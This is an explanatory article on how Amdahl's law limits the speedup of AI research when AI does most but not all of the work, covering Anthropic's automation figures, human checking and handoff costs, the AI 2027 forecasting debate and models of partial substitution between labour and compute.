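# Amdahl's law and the gap between the automated share of AI research and the speed of AI research

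## What does Amdahl's law say, and how does it apply to AI research?

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering that gives the speed of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. The part that stays slow limits the overall speed, however fast the rest becomes. Computer designers have long used the law to judge how much a machine gains from extra processors. More recently, people who study artificial intelligence have applied it to the research AI companies do to build their next models, because AI systems now do some of that research and humans still do the rest.

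Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Adding the work in which Claude does large chunks under close human direction brings the share above 90 percent. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase above 80 percent. Amdahl's law shows how a laboratory can truthfully report that AI does most of its research work while its progress is only modestly faster, so these figures do not imply that research at Anthropic now runs five or ten times as fast as before.

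### Amdahl's argument of 1967

Gene Amdahl designed IBM's System/360 mainframe computers. At a conference in Atlantic City in April 1967, he argued against the growing view that single computers had reached their limit and that large gains could come only from many processors working together. His target was the ILLIAC IV, a planned machine in which one control unit would drive many arithmetic units at once.

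Amdahl (1967) reports that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed in production runs went to "data management housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. This work seemed to be inherently sequential, so extra processors would not shorten it. Amdahl thought engineers might halve the housekeeping on a machine dedicated to one purpose, but that they were highly unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. He concluded that throughput could rise to at most five to seven times the sequential rate. The arithmetic behind that range is easy to reconstruct. If the housekeeping is halved, a fifth of the original work stays sequential, so even if the rest took no time, the job would run only five times as fast. Cutting the housekeeping to a third would leave about 13 percent of the original work and raise the limit to seven and a half times.

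Amdahl's paper gives the reasoning but not the formula. When a newsletter of the engineers' professional body IEEE reprinted it in 2007, the editors remarked that it has no equations and only one figure. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), Amdahl recalled that he had worked out a formula for the talk to estimate the ILLIAC IV's performance, and that he neither published nor kept the figures he showed. He never called the formula "Amdahl's Law". HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015) also says the formula was on his slides, and credits the name to Willis Ware, who wrote the formula down three years after the talk in a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. That report may be Ware's *Limits in computing power* (1971), although its date is a year later than HPCwire's account implies.

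Neither account of the slides is ideal evidence. Amdahl was recalling the debate forty years later, and the tribute's writer was not there. They also differ on the machine, which had 16 arithmetic units in Amdahl's memory and 64 in the tribute. But they agree that he showed the formula in 1967. Amdahl also recalled that no one in the audience challenged the formula, though some thought his range for the parallel part of the work, up to 50 percent, was a bit low. Arguments about AI research also tend to be about the numbers that go into the formula, because the algebra is simple and those numbers are hard to know.

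### The formula and its symbols

In its usual form the law reads:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the fraction of the job's original time spent on the part that gets faster. The task speedup, *s*, is how many times faster that part goes, and the overall speedup, *S*, is how many times faster the whole job goes. To derive the formula, suppose the job originally took one unit of time. The unimproved part still takes 1 − *p*, and the improved part now takes *p*/*s* instead of *p*. The new time is the sum of these two, and *S* is the old time divided by the new time.

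Saylor Academy, which publishes free course texts, illustrates this with a program that takes 20 hours on one processor, of which one hour must run in sequence. So *p* is 19/20, or 0.95. Ten processors cut the other 19 hours to 1.9, so the program finishes in 2.9 hours and *S* is about 6.9. With a hundred processors it finishes in 1.19 hours, about 17 times as fast as with one. With a thousand it takes 1.02 hours, only about ten minutes less than with a hundred. The program always takes at least one hour, however many processors it uses, so *S* can never exceed 20.

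According to HPCwire, Amdahl estimated that the ILLIAC IV's operating system would take 25 to 45 percent of the machine's cycles, and argued that 64 processors would therefore yield only a twofold to fourfold speedup. With *s* = 64, the formula gives similar speedups of 3.8 at 25 percent and 2.2 at 45 percent.

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people who get a faster computer usually give it a bigger problem, which is one way a speedup can exceed the law's limit. For a fixed amount of work, though, the law follows from simple arithmetic.

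### What AI research consists of

When Amdahl's law is applied to AI research, AI systems correspond to the extra processors, and tasks that AI cannot yet perform correspond to the sequential part. The automated share, *p*, is the fraction of research work that AI performs, weighted by the human hours that work used to take.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, develops the analogy with a model that divides a task into many small decisions. Some are "novel", meaning that the AI cannot predict what the human wants, so the human has to specify it. Humans also spend time checking the output and correcting errors. As long as any of this work remains, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, and a better AI only lowers the effort per unit. Liang concedes that much of this result is built into the assumptions, and his simulations run the model without testing it, so the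 paper clarifies the analogy more than it supports it. The model does show that delegation creates human work, because someone has to check the output, which a simple split between human and AI tasks would miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more, and that the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

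The size of the human-only part depends on how researchers spend their time, and there is little data on this. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing resources. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and asked which parts of the work they expected AI to take over. The table combines his findings with a rough division between labour and waiting for computers.

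| Part of the work | Labour or waiting | Ease of automation, according to the 2024 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions and forming hypotheses | Labour, though few hours | Harder |
| Planning experiments in detail | Labour | Unclear |
| Writing prototype code and debugging | Labour, many hours | Easier |
| Running experiments | Some labour to launch and monitor, then waiting for the chips | Easier for monitoring, unclear for organising large runs |
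| Reading results | Labour | Harder |
| Deciding what to train | Labour for the decision, then a long wait for the run | Unclear |

The predicted order has held up better than the predicted dates. The two most optimistic of the eight expected that within five years AI agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, would implement experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Less than two years later, Anthropic claimed that Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, while large gaps remained in choosing goals. This is a company's account of its own product, but there is a concrete example. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, had closed 23 percent of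 the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, with 800 hours of cumulative work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans still had to pick the problem and write the scoring rubric, tasks that take little of a researcher's time. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

A training run takes the same time on the same chips whether a person or an AI launches it. Anthropic likewise writes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses computing power. The automated share, *p*, counts human hours, so it leaves out time spent waiting for computers. Suppose a project takes six weeks of labour and four weeks of waiting for results. If AI makes all the labour three times as fast, the project shrinks from ten weeks to six, a speedup of only about 1.7. Real laboratories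 lose less than this because researchers can do other work while they wait, but they cannot avoid the wait altogether when the next experiment depends on the result of the last.

### Share, speedup and pace

The automated share of AI research, the speed of that research, and the rate at which AI improves are three different quantities, and one can change while the others barely change. Public discussion often treats the automated share as a measure of research speed, or even of how fast AI improves.

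The overall speedup depends on the task speedup as well as the automated share, and companies rarely report the task speedup. Anthropic gives one example, in which Claude took about two hours to trace a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The work would normally have taken two to three days, so with eight-hour days the task speedup is 8 to 12. If an engineer spent a quarter of the week on such faults, a tenfold speedup on all of them would make the whole week's work only 1.3 times as fast. A large automated share with a small task speedup is just as possible. If AI takes part in 90 percent of the work, as at Anthropic, but makes that work only 1.5 times as fast because a human still directs each step, the overall speedup is 1.4, far below the tenfold ceiling for a 90 percent share. One of Owen's interviewees similarly warned that automation might have a much greater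 or much smaller effect than a count of researcher hours suggests.

The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve per year. Faster research work should raise it, but it is uncertain by how much. Owen gives two reasons for doubt: experiments compete for limited computing power, and extra output on the tasks that matter today may bring diminishing returns. The workshop participants whom Toner and colleagues describe agreed that companies use AI more in research with each new generation of models, but disagreed on whether progress would accelerate or plateau. Toner and colleagues add that new data on automation may not resolve the dispute, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

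Anthropic's other figures correspond only loosely to the middle quantity. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Both figures concern individual output, which is not a direct measure of how fast Claude models improve.

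The difference matters for policy because developers could agree in advance on a pause trigger, a measurement and a threshold at which they would slow or halt AI development. If the trigger were an automated share of 90 percent, it would treat a laboratory that works 1.4 times as fast as before the same as one that works nine times as fast. The automated share still has some appeal as a trigger because it is a single number, it rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months on Anthropic's index, and the outside evaluators whom the company plans to embed could check it. Interest in such a measure is also growing. Anthropic asked in June for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development, and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company published the index with a remark that the world is considering a slower pace.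 Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes the measurements released alongside the index as helping to communicate the pace of AI development.

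## Why does automating 90 percent of research tasks give at most a tenfold speedup?

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work, and AI becomes able to do the tasks that took up 90 of those hours. Even if the AI does them instantly and without mistakes, a researcher still has to work the other 10 hours. The project then takes 10 hours instead of 100, a tenfold speedup. The speedup can rise further only if AI takes over some of the last 10 hours.

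The formula for Amdahl's law gives the same answer. In S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s), the term p/s shrinks towards zero as the task speedup, s, grows, so the overall speedup approaches a limit:

S = 1/(1 − p)

When the automated share, p, is 0.9, the speedup is at most 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The limit is much lower when the share is small. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of an AI that generates candidate designs, a step that makes up a fifth of the work. If the AI does this step 20 times as fast, the whole job goes 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.25.

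The tenfold limit assumes that the project still needs all 10 hours of human-only work, however much AI produces. It also takes the 90 percent as given, although that figure depends on how one divides research into tasks and weights them.

### Why the real speedup is lower

AI takes time to do its tasks. If it does them ten times as fast as people did, the 90 hours shrink to 9, the project takes 19 hours, and the speedup is 5.3. If it does them only twice as fast, the project takes 55 hours and the speedup is 1.8. To get a ninefold speedup, close to the tenfold limit, AI would have to do its tasks 81 times as fast as people.

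A laboratory can try to speed up tasks by putting more AI agents on the same work, but the agents wait for one another. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports timings for agent teams of different sizes. Larger teams gained almost nothing where most steps depended on earlier ones. Even on highly parallel tasks, teams sped up by much less than Amdahl's law allows, although the researchers had divided up the work in advance to make coordination easier.

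People also have to check what the AI produces. If checking takes a tenth of the time the tasks used to take, it adds 9 hours, and the speedup is 5.3 again even with an instant AI. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that AI may produce a derivation or a data analysis within moments, but finding out whether it is reliable can mean reading the original sources, reproducing the result or running an experiment. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), a team used GPT-5.4 Pro to find a counterexample concerning AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. Asking the models to criticise the solution reduced false claims but did not catch every error, and the team's members found their own review "extremely tedious". The team concluded that AI had mostly moved human effort from producing arguments to verifying them.

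*GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), collected ordinary professional tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of them, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, but its attempt beat the expert's work only 39 percent of the time. If an expert reviews every attempt and redoes the task in the other 61 percent of cases, the average time is about 360 minutes, a speedup of only 1.12 over working without AI. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the speedup is 1.39.

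These figures probably understate what GPT-5 could do, because a flawed draft often needs a small repair rather than a complete redo. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalculated the one-attempt case assuming that repairs take no time, and got a speedup of 3.6. Even a flawless, instant model would reach only 3.7, or 404 divided by 109, if people took as long to review its work. That ceiling applies to newer models too, but it would rise if review took less than 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues measured that time as experts graded each task for the first time, and a supervisor who knows the task might be quicker.

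When people review an AI's work, *s* should be the task speedup after review and repair. If an AI did 90 percent of a project at GPT-5's raw speedup of 90 times, the project would go 9.1 times as fast. With the 3.7 times speedup of a flawless model whose work people still review, it would go 2.9 times as fast, and with the measured speedup of 1.39 times, only 1.3 times as fast. These are only illustrations, because GDPval's tasks are not AI research, but they show how much a model's raw speed can overstate the speedup of a whole project.

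Checking time also falls more slowly than the AI's error rate. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a worker looks for errors until continuing is not worth the time. A tenfold fall in the error rate saves a fixed number of minutes per task, whether errors fall from 10 percent to 1 percent or from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, each tenfold fall saves about 11.5 minutes. This pattern depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors, and Lijo shows that it fails under other assumptions. Once errors are rare enough, the worker in the model is better off not checking at all, but first needs evidence that they are that rare. In one of Lijo's examples, that takes 352 drafts in a row without an error.

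A company can check less, which makes the work look faster but lets more mistakes through. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skips the check and finishes in six, a fifteenfold speedup that leaves both errors in. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer. When told that drafts were wrong 3 percent of the time, although the true rate was 30 percent, it checked far fewer figures and passed 22.5 percent of the briefs with an error. When told the true rate, it passed none. The experiment used a single AI model with the costs of errors written into its instructions, so the result may not carry over to people.

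AI could also do some of the checking. Anthropic estimated that if Claude had automatically reviewed every code change, it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

Mistakes that people do find also add time. If a tenth of the AI's work is wrong and people redo it at their old speed, that adds another 9 hours, and the speedup with an instant AI is again 5.3. In effect, the rework lowers the automated share from 90 to 81 percent. Mistakes add less time if the AI can fix them once someone points them out.

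Handoffs between people and AI also add to the human hours. Suppose the 10 human hours are split into 40 quarter-hours because the AI keeps stopping for a decision or an answer. If the researcher needs 15 minutes each time to recall the context, the 10 hours become 20 and the speedup falls to 5. If the AI could work alone for longer, so that the 10 hours came in ten one-hour blocks, recalling the context would take only two and a half hours and the speedup would be 8. An AI that interrupts people less often can therefore speed up a project even if it takes over no new tasks.

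Software developers already notice this problem. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several AI coding sessions at once, most often three. The developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and they struggled to recover context after interruptions. The researchers then built a tool that helps plan the work, logs what each agent does and shows which one needs attention. In a test on short tasks with 16 developers, the tool raised the number of tickets, or small coding jobs, completed per unit of time by 63 percent. It did not significantly improve how well developers felt they could redirect the agents.

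Waiting for people also limits the speedup. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Claude works for the remaining fifth, so even an infinitely fast Claude would make such a session only 1.25 times as fast. The waiting does not necessarily take up people's time, because one person can look after several sessions.

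The table shows what each cost does to the 100-hour project when AI does 90 hours' worth of tasks.

| Assumption | Hours the project takes | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| AI does its tasks instantly | 10 | 10 |
| AI does its tasks 10 times as fast as people | 19 | 5.3 |
| AI does its tasks twice as fast as people | 55 | 1.8 |
| Instant AI, with 9 hours of checking | 19 | 5.3 |
| Instant AI, with people redoing a tenth of its work | 19 | 5.3 |
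| Instant AI, with 40 handoffs that cost 15 minutes each | 20 | 5 |
| AI 10 times as fast, with the checking, rework and handoffs | 47 | 2.1 |

One extra term in the formula covers all of the added human work:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s + c)

Here *c* is the time people spend on checking, rework and regaining context, as a fraction of the project's original time. In the last row of the table, *c* is 0.28, which would limit the speedup to 2.6 even if the AI worked instantly. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a researcher can check one part while the AI works on the next, the project finishes sooner than the table suggests.

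### One project sooner, or more projects

A tenfold speedup can mean that a laboratory finishes a project in a tenth of the time, or that it finishes ten times as many projects a year. For a researcher working alone on one project at a time, the two go together, but a team can achieve one without the other.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of labor, and ten people finish it in 10 hours by working in parallel. Nine of them write and run code, and one chooses the experiments and interprets the results. AI then takes over all the coding. The tenth person still needs 10 hours, so the team still completes one project every 10 hours. Output rises only if the other nine move to tasks that only humans can do. If they can all choose and interpret experiments as well as the tenth person, the team can run ten projects at once. Its output then rises tenfold, although each project still takes 10 hours.

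The total number of human hours is therefore a poor guide to when a project will finish. The finishing date depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, and on when people are available. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives the example of a mandatory review at a fixed time. If the AI already finishes its work before the review, a faster AI does not change the finishing date.

A single researcher also reaches the limit by moving time to other work. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, considers a researcher who spends half of each week coding. If AI reduces coding time to zero, the researcher can spend the whole week on everything else and do twice as much of it. If each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, output then doubles and can rise no further. Kwa argues that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code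 does not fit such a strict limit, and infers that more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of the other.

People may find it hard to move to the human-only tasks. Anthropic says that careers there typically start with tasks someone else has specified and lead, at the most senior levels, to deciding which problems are worth working on. AI often takes over junior staff's tasks first, and the remaining tasks require experience they don't yet have. Anthropic also reports that its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, which suggests that the time and capacity to follow them up have become scarce.

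Liang's model of delegated work also covers teams. Each extra person adds coordination work, which grows as AI lets everyone produce more, because the team has to fit all the output together. When AI cuts the human effort per unit of work to a tenth, the team size that finishes a given task soonest falls from 100 people to about 18. The finishing time falls from 100 units to 55, so the task finishes only 1.8 times as fast. The tenfold gain is in labour, since 18 people working for 55 units use only a tenth as much, and the other 82 people are free to work on other projects. Liang chose the amount of coordination work himself, so the exact numbers mean little.

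Running more projects at once also brings more handoffs. One developer with five or six sessions open told Long and colleagues about "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". A laboratory that uses the hours it saves to run more projects will lose some of those hours to switching between them.

### Why the last few percent matter so much

The limit on the speedup, 1/(1 − p), rises slowly at first and very steeply near full automation. It goes from 2 to 2.1 when AI's share of the work rises from 50 to 53 percent, and from 10 to 14.3 when the share rises from 90 to 93 percent. Both steps save three hours of a 100-hour project, but those hours are 6 percent of the remaining work in the first case and 30 percent in the second.

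This makes a high automated share a poor basis for estimating speed. If a laboratory measures a share of 90 percent and could be wrong by three points either way, the limit on the speedup could be from 7.7 to 14.3. The same error around 50 percent gives a range from 1.9 to 2.1. The next table shows how the limit changes with the share, and what happens if AI does its tasks only ten times as fast as people.

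| Automated share | Limit, if AI is instant | Speedup, if AI is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 87% | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 93% | 14.3 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

A finite task speedup makes the curve much flatter, because the overall speedup can never exceed the speedup of the tasks themselves.

A few percentage points in the share of work that is routine can also change a forecast substantially. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Liang argues that this fits Amdahl's law if about 90 percent of scientific work is routine, since the speedup is then about tenfold. But a tenfold speedup turns a century into 10 years, the slow end of Amodei's range. Reaching 5 years would take a twentyfold speedup, which would require at least 95 percent of the work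 to be routine.

Pistillo and colleagues conclude from the same steep curve that the incentive to remove people from research grows as automation increases, especially for companies that compete with one another. Each further step towards full automation speeds up research more than the last. This follows from the formula if AI does every new task as quickly and reliably as the earlier ones. But companies are likely to start with the tasks AI does best, so the last tasks may need more checking and rework and bring a smaller gain. The incentive would then still exist, but it would be weaker than the simple limit suggests.

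### Working back from a speedup to a share

The formula can also be turned around, to find the automated share that a given speedup requires:

p = (1 − 1/S)/(1 − 1/s)

The numerator is the fraction of its original time that the whole project saves, and the denominator is the fraction that each automated task saves. To double its speed, for example, a project has to save half of its time. If AI does its tasks ten times as fast as people, each automated task saves 90 percent of its time, so AI has to do 0.5/0.9, or about 56 percent, of the work. That share rises to 67 percent if AI is four times as fast, and to 100 percent if it is only twice as fast. When *s* is smaller than *S*, the formula gives a share above 100 percent, so even automating every task at that speedup would not be enough.

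This gives a quick test of claims about AI research. For example, a laboratory could not, on these assumptions, work five times as fast while AI did 60 percent of its work, because even an instant AI would have to do 80 percent. Again, *s* should account for checking, rework and the time people take to regain context, or the formula will give too small a share.

Because the curve is steep, calculating the automated share from a measured speedup is more reliable than calculating the speedup from the share. If AI does its tasks almost instantly and the speedup is somewhere between 8 and 14, the automated share has to be between about 87 and 93 percent. Since even a fairly exact share gives only a rough idea of speed, a laboratory that wants to know how much faster it works should measure its speed directly.

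### The novelty bottleneck

Amdahl's law does not explain why some work should stay with people. In Liang's model, the reason is that some decisions are novel and need new judgement. Liang writes their share as ν, the Greek letter nu, and it takes the place of 1 − p in Amdahl's formula. Total human effort, *H*, on a task made up of *E* small decisions is:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The three added terms are the times needed per decision to check the AI's output, correct its errors and break the task into pieces the AI can handle. They correspond to the extra term *c* in the formula for the 100-hour project.

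In one of Liang's simulations, only 10 percent of the decisions are novel, which would limit the speedup to tenfold if people only had to specify those decisions. But they also have to check the AI's work and fix its mistakes, so their total effort is about 38 percent of what the task would take without AI, a speedup of 2.7. In another simulation, 80 percent of the decisions are novel, and delegating the task takes about twice as much effort as doing it without AI. When 30 percent of the decisions are novel, human effort falls from 84 percent to 36 percent of the no-AI level if the AI makes fewer mistakes and corrects most of them itself.

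These numbers depend on Liang's assumptions, because the simulations only run his model. He chose the AI's success rates and counted each correction as twice the cost of a specification. The share of novel decisions is also not the same as their share of hours, because a novel decision may take much more or much less time than a routine one.

Liang lists conditions under which the model would fail. One high-level instruction might settle many smaller decisions. Automated tests or formal proofs might replace human checking, as they already do in parts of programming and mathematics. An AI that learned during a task might need less and less guidance as it went on. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, although he wrote in March 2026 that no current system did it. He also expects the novel share to shrink as AI systems learn from more examples and companies write down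 their conventions and preferences. The tenfold limit for a 90 percent share applies only while the other 10 percent still needs people.

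## When can the speedup exceed the limit set by the remaining human tasks?

The tenfold limit for a 90 percent share applies when the mix of work stays the same, so that a laboratory gains nothing by doing more of the automated tasks. But when work costs almost nothing, people tend to do more of it. If the extra AI work can replace some of the scarce human work, research can go more than ten times as fast while people still do the same tenth of the tasks.

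### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

Gustafson objected that people use a faster computer to run a larger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid, and wait about as long as before. The parallel part of the work grows with the problem, while the sequential part hardly grows.

His version of the formula starts from the time the job takes on the new machine. Suppose a run takes one hour there, and the parallel part fills a fraction *q* of that hour. A single processor would need 1 − *q* hours for the sequential part and *q* × *s* hours for the rest, so the speedup is:

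S = (1 − q) + q × s

With *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 100, the speedup is 90.1. Amdahl's formula with *p* = 0.9 and the same *s* gives 9.2. The results are consistent because they describe different jobs. The old machine would have spent about 99.9 percent of its time on the parallel part of the larger problem, and Amdahl's formula also gives about 90 with that share.

In the 100-hour project, suppose AI does its tasks instantly and the researchers ask for ten times as much of this work, perhaps ten variants of every experiment instead of one. They still spend 10 hours themselves. The larger project would have taken 910 hours by hand, so its speedup by Gustafson's measure is 91. But no one would have spent 910 hours on it before, because researchers usually learn less from the tenth variant than from the first. Counting the extra AI work at full value gives 91, and ignoring it gives Amdahl's figure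 of 10. The real gain depends on how far extra experiments can make up for limited human judgement about which ones to run.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

People who forecast AI progress have argued about the same question. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes how AI could become superhuman within a few years. The forecast behind it estimates how long each advance would take human researchers alone, then divides that time by the speedup AI would provide. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds up the human-only times and gets well over a century. The forecast uses a speedup of 5 once AI matches the best coders, 25 once it matches the best AI researchers, 250 once it far surpasses them, and 2,000 at superintelligence.

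Newman objected that such speedups require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work. By Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speedup is possible only if human-only tasks make up at most 4 percent of the work, and a 2,000-fold speedup only if they make up at most 0.05 percent. AI research also includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and informally checking how a model behaves, and Newman expected some of these activities to be hard to automate. A commenter in the discussion argued that if research consists of 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1 percent of the work, and AI gives no real help with ten of them, progress can be at most 100 times as fast.

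The forecast had anticipated the objection with a counterexample, an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but cannot carry them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of 2, but the AI could exceed that by choosing much more informative experiments. Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, whereas research has many, and they cannot all make up for one another. He also considered choosing experiments an advanced skill, which he expected AI to acquire after learning to carry them out. That order has held so far at Anthropic, where Claude is better at carrying out experiments than at choosing goals. The counterexample shows that the limit can be exceeded, but it relies on a skill that AI is acquiring late.

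Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, argued that the forecast's milestones rule out the problem by definition, because a "superhuman AI researcher" must be able to do any task that would otherwise hold up the rest. Newman accepted this, and in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* he withdrew his claim that the law would limit progress after each milestone. But he thought the milestones might take longer to reach, since an AI that can do all of this would have to be close to superhuman at almost everything. The dispute was then about when AI would reach the milestones. Greenblatt's argument does not apply to a laboratory that has automated only 90 percent of its work.

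Others in the discussion argued that AI can push the speedup past this limit without being better than people at the hardest activities, if it is faster. If AI only matches people on the last 1 percent of the work but does it 30 times as fast, the limit on the speedup rises from 100 to 3,000. This works only if AI can do the activity at all. Newman pointed out that many fast copies of an AI that chooses experiments badly may be of very little use, so people would still have to choose the experiments.

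One commenter reversed the usual argument from Amdahl's law, suggesting that human research may be slow because people are especially bad at one essential activity, and that an AI that was good at it could speed up everything. Suppose 199 activities took people a year each, one took a century, and all could run in parallel. An AI that was half as fast as people at some of the 199 but 100 times as fast at the last could finish in two years. The reply was that no one had named such an activity.

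Another commenter argued that Newman had overlooked the more important constraint, computing power. Mathematics also consists of many different tasks, the commenter argued, yet a billion fast copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians would surely speed up pure mathematics more than a thousandfold. AI research, unlike pure mathematics, needs chips for its experiments. The commenter guessed that much better judgement could make a fixed amount of computing more than 100 times as useful, because the median employee at an AI company is probably ten times worse at using it than the best. The 100-fold figure extrapolates beyond human ability from a guess about the differences between people.

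### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland turn the question about computing power into a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which compares three imaginary AI companies. According to the post's comparison table, all three have the same total computing power but differ in staff and in how much time they have.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
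|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | No one above today's median | Similar to a frontier company that has grown quickly | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company without automation. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if losing staff, time and talent slows research tenfold, a comparable gain should speed it up at least about tenfold, and his best guess is a 20-fold speedup. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why the loss would matter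 so much more than the gain.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several possible explanations. Extra staff get in one another's way, which is why Greenblatt and Lifland gave AutomatedCorp 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp but cut SlowCorp's staff to only a fifth of NormalCorp's. A few outstanding researchers may also matter more than a high average. The most serious explanation comes from a comparison with farming, where a hundredth of the usual water produces far less wheat but a hundred times the usual water barely helps, because land runs short.

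Suppose research output is the harmonic mean of labour and computing power, which start out equal. Cutting labour to a tenth would make research 5.5 times slower, but a tenfold increase would make it only 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour could more than double its speed. In this model, SlowCorp could be ten times slower than NormalCorp while AutomatedCorp was less than twice as fast as NormalCorp.

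Greenblatt doubts that today's companies are at such a balance point. The amount of computing in AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012, so it would be a coincidence if labour and computing were in balance now. But companies make decisions about hiring and buying chips together, which would tend to keep the two in balance as both grow. Greenblatt replies that money cannot buy people who think faster, so companies may have too little labour for their chips. Neither side has tested this with an experiment, and the guess of 20 is an intuition about hypothetical companies.

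AI can do all of the research at AutomatedCorp, so the thought experiment has little bearing on a laboratory where people still do a tenth of the research.

### A formula for partial substitution

Tadepalli (2026), of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, models that intermediate case in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The model divides research into many small tasks, weighted by the human hours they take. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share *p*. The company has a fixed research staff, *L*, and effective compute, *X*, which is the labour its AI systems supply, in human-researcher equivalents.

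How the tasks combine depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. Tadepalli assumes that σ lies between 0 and 1, so extra automated work helps but can never fully replace the human-only tasks.

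The company moves its staff to the human-only tasks, and AI does the rest. Research capacity, *R*, is then:

R/L = [p^(1/σ) × (X/L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−p)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Before automation, people do every task and R/L is 1. The formula holds as long as AI puts at least as much labour into each automated task as people put into each of theirs. If there is less AI labour than that, some people go back to automated tasks, and capacity is *L* + *X*.

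As *X* grows, the first term inside the brackets shrinks to zero, because its exponent is negative when σ is below 1. The second term then sets the limit, which Tadepalli calls the human-bottleneck bound:

R/L = (1−p)^(−1/(1−σ))

With *p* = 0.9, the bound is 10^(1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0 it is 10, which is Amdahl's limit. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 2 and the bound is 100. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value, the exponent is 2.56 and the bound is 366.

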